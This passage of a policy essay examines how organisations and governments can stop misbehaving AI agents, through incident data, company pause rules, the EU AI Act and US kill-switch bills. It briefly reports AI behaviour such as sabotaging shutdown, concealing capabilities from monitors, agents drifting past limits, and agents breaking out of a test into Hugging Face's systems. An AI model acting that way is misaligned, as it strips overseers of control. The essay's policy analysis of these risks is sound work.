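When a stop was possible but did not happen, the reason depended on the type of system. In cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to use it. Cases involving physical harm or agentic systems mostly lacked a technical way to stop the system.

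The finding about agents does not fit well with Perez's view that stopping is "not, at bottom, an engineering problem," because authority to stop an agent is of little use if the software provides no way to stop it. The invoice company should probably build and test its switch before spending much time on the rules for using it.

Stops became more likely as systems became more autonomous. Perez takes this as an early sign of a problem particular to agents. Another explanation is that a crash by a driverless car attracts police, cameras and regulators, which makes a stop more likely both to happen and to be recorded.

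The method has limits that more coding would not remove. The database holds only reported incidents, so it may leave out many cases in which a quick stop prevented any harm worth reporting. The 80% is therefore not the share of all AI failures that run unchecked. Reports may also omit stops that companies made quietly.

Deciding whether a stop "was possible" means judging something that did not happen, often from a short account. Two models that agree may be making the same mistake, since models from different companies can share weaknesses. Agents that make payments are also new and probably account for few of the 1,213 incidents.

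### Rules for one company's switch

The clerk who first sees an invoice agent's payments should be able to pause it herself, because a ten-minute pause rarely harms anyone. A manager can then decide whether to cut off the agent's access completely. California's refinery rule lets most employees only recommend a shutdown, which makes sense where a badly timed stop can start a fire.

One person should be enough to stop the agent. Suppose the company names two managers, and each answers the phone at night 80% of the time, independently of the other. If either may order the stop, the company can reach whoever it needs 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% of the time. If both must agree, that falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Requiring two people makes more sense for the restart, which can wait until morning.

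When the agent is part of software the company has bought, the vendor may control some of the switches. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should stop the agent. The contract should settle this and let the customer stop its own agent without waiting for the vendor.

The evidence the manager needs depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is misbehaving, *L* the further loss if she waits to check, and *C* the cost of a needless stop. She should stop the agent when the expected cost of waiting is higher:

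*p × L > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (C + L)*

At six payments a minute, the agent would make 720 payments worth $712,800 during two hours of checking. If a needless stop costs $500 in staff time, she should stop the agent when the probability that something is wrong exceeds about 0.07%. If a needless stop at the end of the month would cause $20,000 in late fees, the threshold rises to about 2.7%, but a reasonable suspicion is enough in both cases.

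Nobody can estimate such a probability precisely during an incident, so the company should list in advance the signs that justify a stop. The list should include patterns as well as single events. Perez cites a study of agents that drift past their limits in small steps, where a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps before they occurred.

Aviation regulators also require less evidence to ground an aircraft than to let it fly again. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. The planes could fly again only after the regulator had specified repairs and each aircraft had received them.

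The company's rules also have to cover a manager who stops the agent and turns out to be wrong. London's railway byelaws punish people who activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause", which protects anyone who makes an honest mistake. The invoice company could adopt the same test and bear the cost of a reasonable false alarm itself, rather than making the manager bear it.

Even with written rules, people may not stop an agent when they should. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but a study cited by Perez found that they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. If highly trained pilots with clear authority often don't stop, a clerk who has never practised stopping an agent could easily hesitate too.

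### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to halt it in a safe state. The provider, which puts the system on the market, must build in that ability. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must ensure that people exercise the oversight. Article 26(5) also requires deployers to suspend a system if they have "reason to consider" that it presents a serious enough risk.

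These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

The invoice agent would probably fall outside Article 14 even then. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies common agents by what they do. It treats finance and accounting agents as high-risk if they judge creditworthiness. For agents that process invoices without doing so, it lists mainly data protection duties. The Act therefore gives the company no general duty to fit this agent with a stop button, however much money it handles.

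Nannini and colleagues also explain why a law aimed at AI developers may not apply to the company that runs an agent. When an agent is built on somebody else's model, the model developer has duties for the model, while the agent's provider and deployer have separate duties for the system. If the invoice company built its own agent on a purchased model, it could be both provider and deployer, but it would not take over the model developer's duties.

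Perez criticises the Act for leaving open who in an organisation may order a suspension, what evidence that person needs, and when the system may run again. He also surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when to resume.

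### Three American bills

Congress had not created a federal system for stopping AI by early October 2026, according to Perez. President Trump's June executive order on advanced AI doesn't provide one either. State AI laws require reports, assessments or disclosures but don't give anyone the power to halt a running system. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it.

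The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The text is dated 13 July, so the sponsors drafted it before that disclosure.

The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. It would apply to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would order the company to act and would have no switch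 of its own.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The system, or someone else, sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Unintended conduct by the system causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
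- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must preserve the model and its operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

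The bill answers several of Perez's questions better than European law does, although it sets no conditions for lifting an order. Its definition of an incident also excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the company could argue that such an intrusion would not count as an incident. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

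Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Senator Rand Paul objected and proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected that idea because he thought it would cause delay. The bill did not advance, but it remained pending.

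Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's Stop Rogue AI Act deals with organisations that have agents on their networks. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* reports that it would direct NIST to write standards for finding, verifying, monitoring and controlling agents. Gottheimer wants organisations to be able to cut off an agent's access "the second something looks wrong", a much lower threshold than the Kill Switch Act's. Private companies normally follow NIST standards voluntarily, so the bill may not oblige the invoice company to do anything. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the bill was expected to be introduced on 3 September, but a release from Gottheimer's office gives the date as 9 September.

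| Measure | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(5) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Build in a stop; oversee the system and suspend it when it presents a risk | Law, with these duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The largest AI companies | Keep the ability to stop their systems and obey federal orders | Introduced on 23 July 2026 |
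| AI Emergency Button Act | Sellers of advanced models | Fit a kill switch and decide when to use it | Senate fast track blocked on 16 September 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST | Write standards for organisations that have agents on their networks | Introduced in September 2026 |

A bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune may overtake all three American bills. Semafor reports a view in Congress that it is the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Its draft text was not public when Semafor published its report, but Cruz said the bill would address catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, which have little to do with a company's invoice agent.

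### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government tried to stop some people from using two AI models, and everybody lost access. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of approved organisations could use, but with classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

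On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards as evidence but published no specific security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Before restoring full access, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the method.

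An operator can stop part of an agent's work only if the software's records distinguish that part from the rest. If the invoice company wants to suspend payments to foreign suppliers but its software does not record where each supplier is based, it will have to suspend every payment. The company should decide in advance which groups of users, accounts or tasks it may need to stop separately, and test whether the software can do so.

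Customers also need a plan for losing access to a model through no fault of their own. An invoice agent that relied on Fable 5 would have stopped working on 12 June, even if it had made no errors. The company using the agent could have switched it to another model or paid urgent invoices by hand.

Lieu uses the episode to argue for his bill. He describes the export order as a "blunt trade instrument" and says the government had no defined risk thresholds or graduated options. His bill would add both, but it might not have prevented this outage, because it would leave the export powers in place and a more precise order would have faced the same lack of information about nationality.

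### The case against a broad mandate

Opponents of a general legal requirement object that a shutdown could hurt people who depend on the system. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Lieu's bill would not directly cover most such software, because its cost and revenue thresholds exclude smaller developers. However, a medical product built on a covered model could stop working if that model were shut down. The bill requires the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

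A second difficulty is deciding what should trigger an order. Read literally, the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario could cover the deceived invoice agent if it ran on a covered model, because the model would be pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor the company intended. Nobody would expect the Secretary of Homeland Security to respond to a series of $990 payments, and the proportionality requirement should prevent a drastic order. Even so, companies could reasonably ask for a clearer minimum level of harm.

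Courts have objected to broad stops before. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government replaced the order with another that had the same effect. Some rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, so part of the economic damage outlasted the stop.

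Some systems have no single owner who could carry out an order to shut them down. Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal AI kill switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download can't switch off the copies on other people's computers. Rebholz advises organisations to control their own agents and keep outside agents away from their systems.

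These objections are stronger against a power to shut down whole models than against a duty on each organisation to be able to stop the agents it runs. The invoice company can stop its own agent without affecting other customers of the same model. Perez proposes a duty to maintain a way to stop agents at each point where a halt is possible, with backups in case the stop fails. He also proposes a public emergency power over the underlying infrastructure and access to the evidence for regulators. The emergency power would need the clearest limits, because a mistake could disconnect thousands of companies whose agents were working properly.
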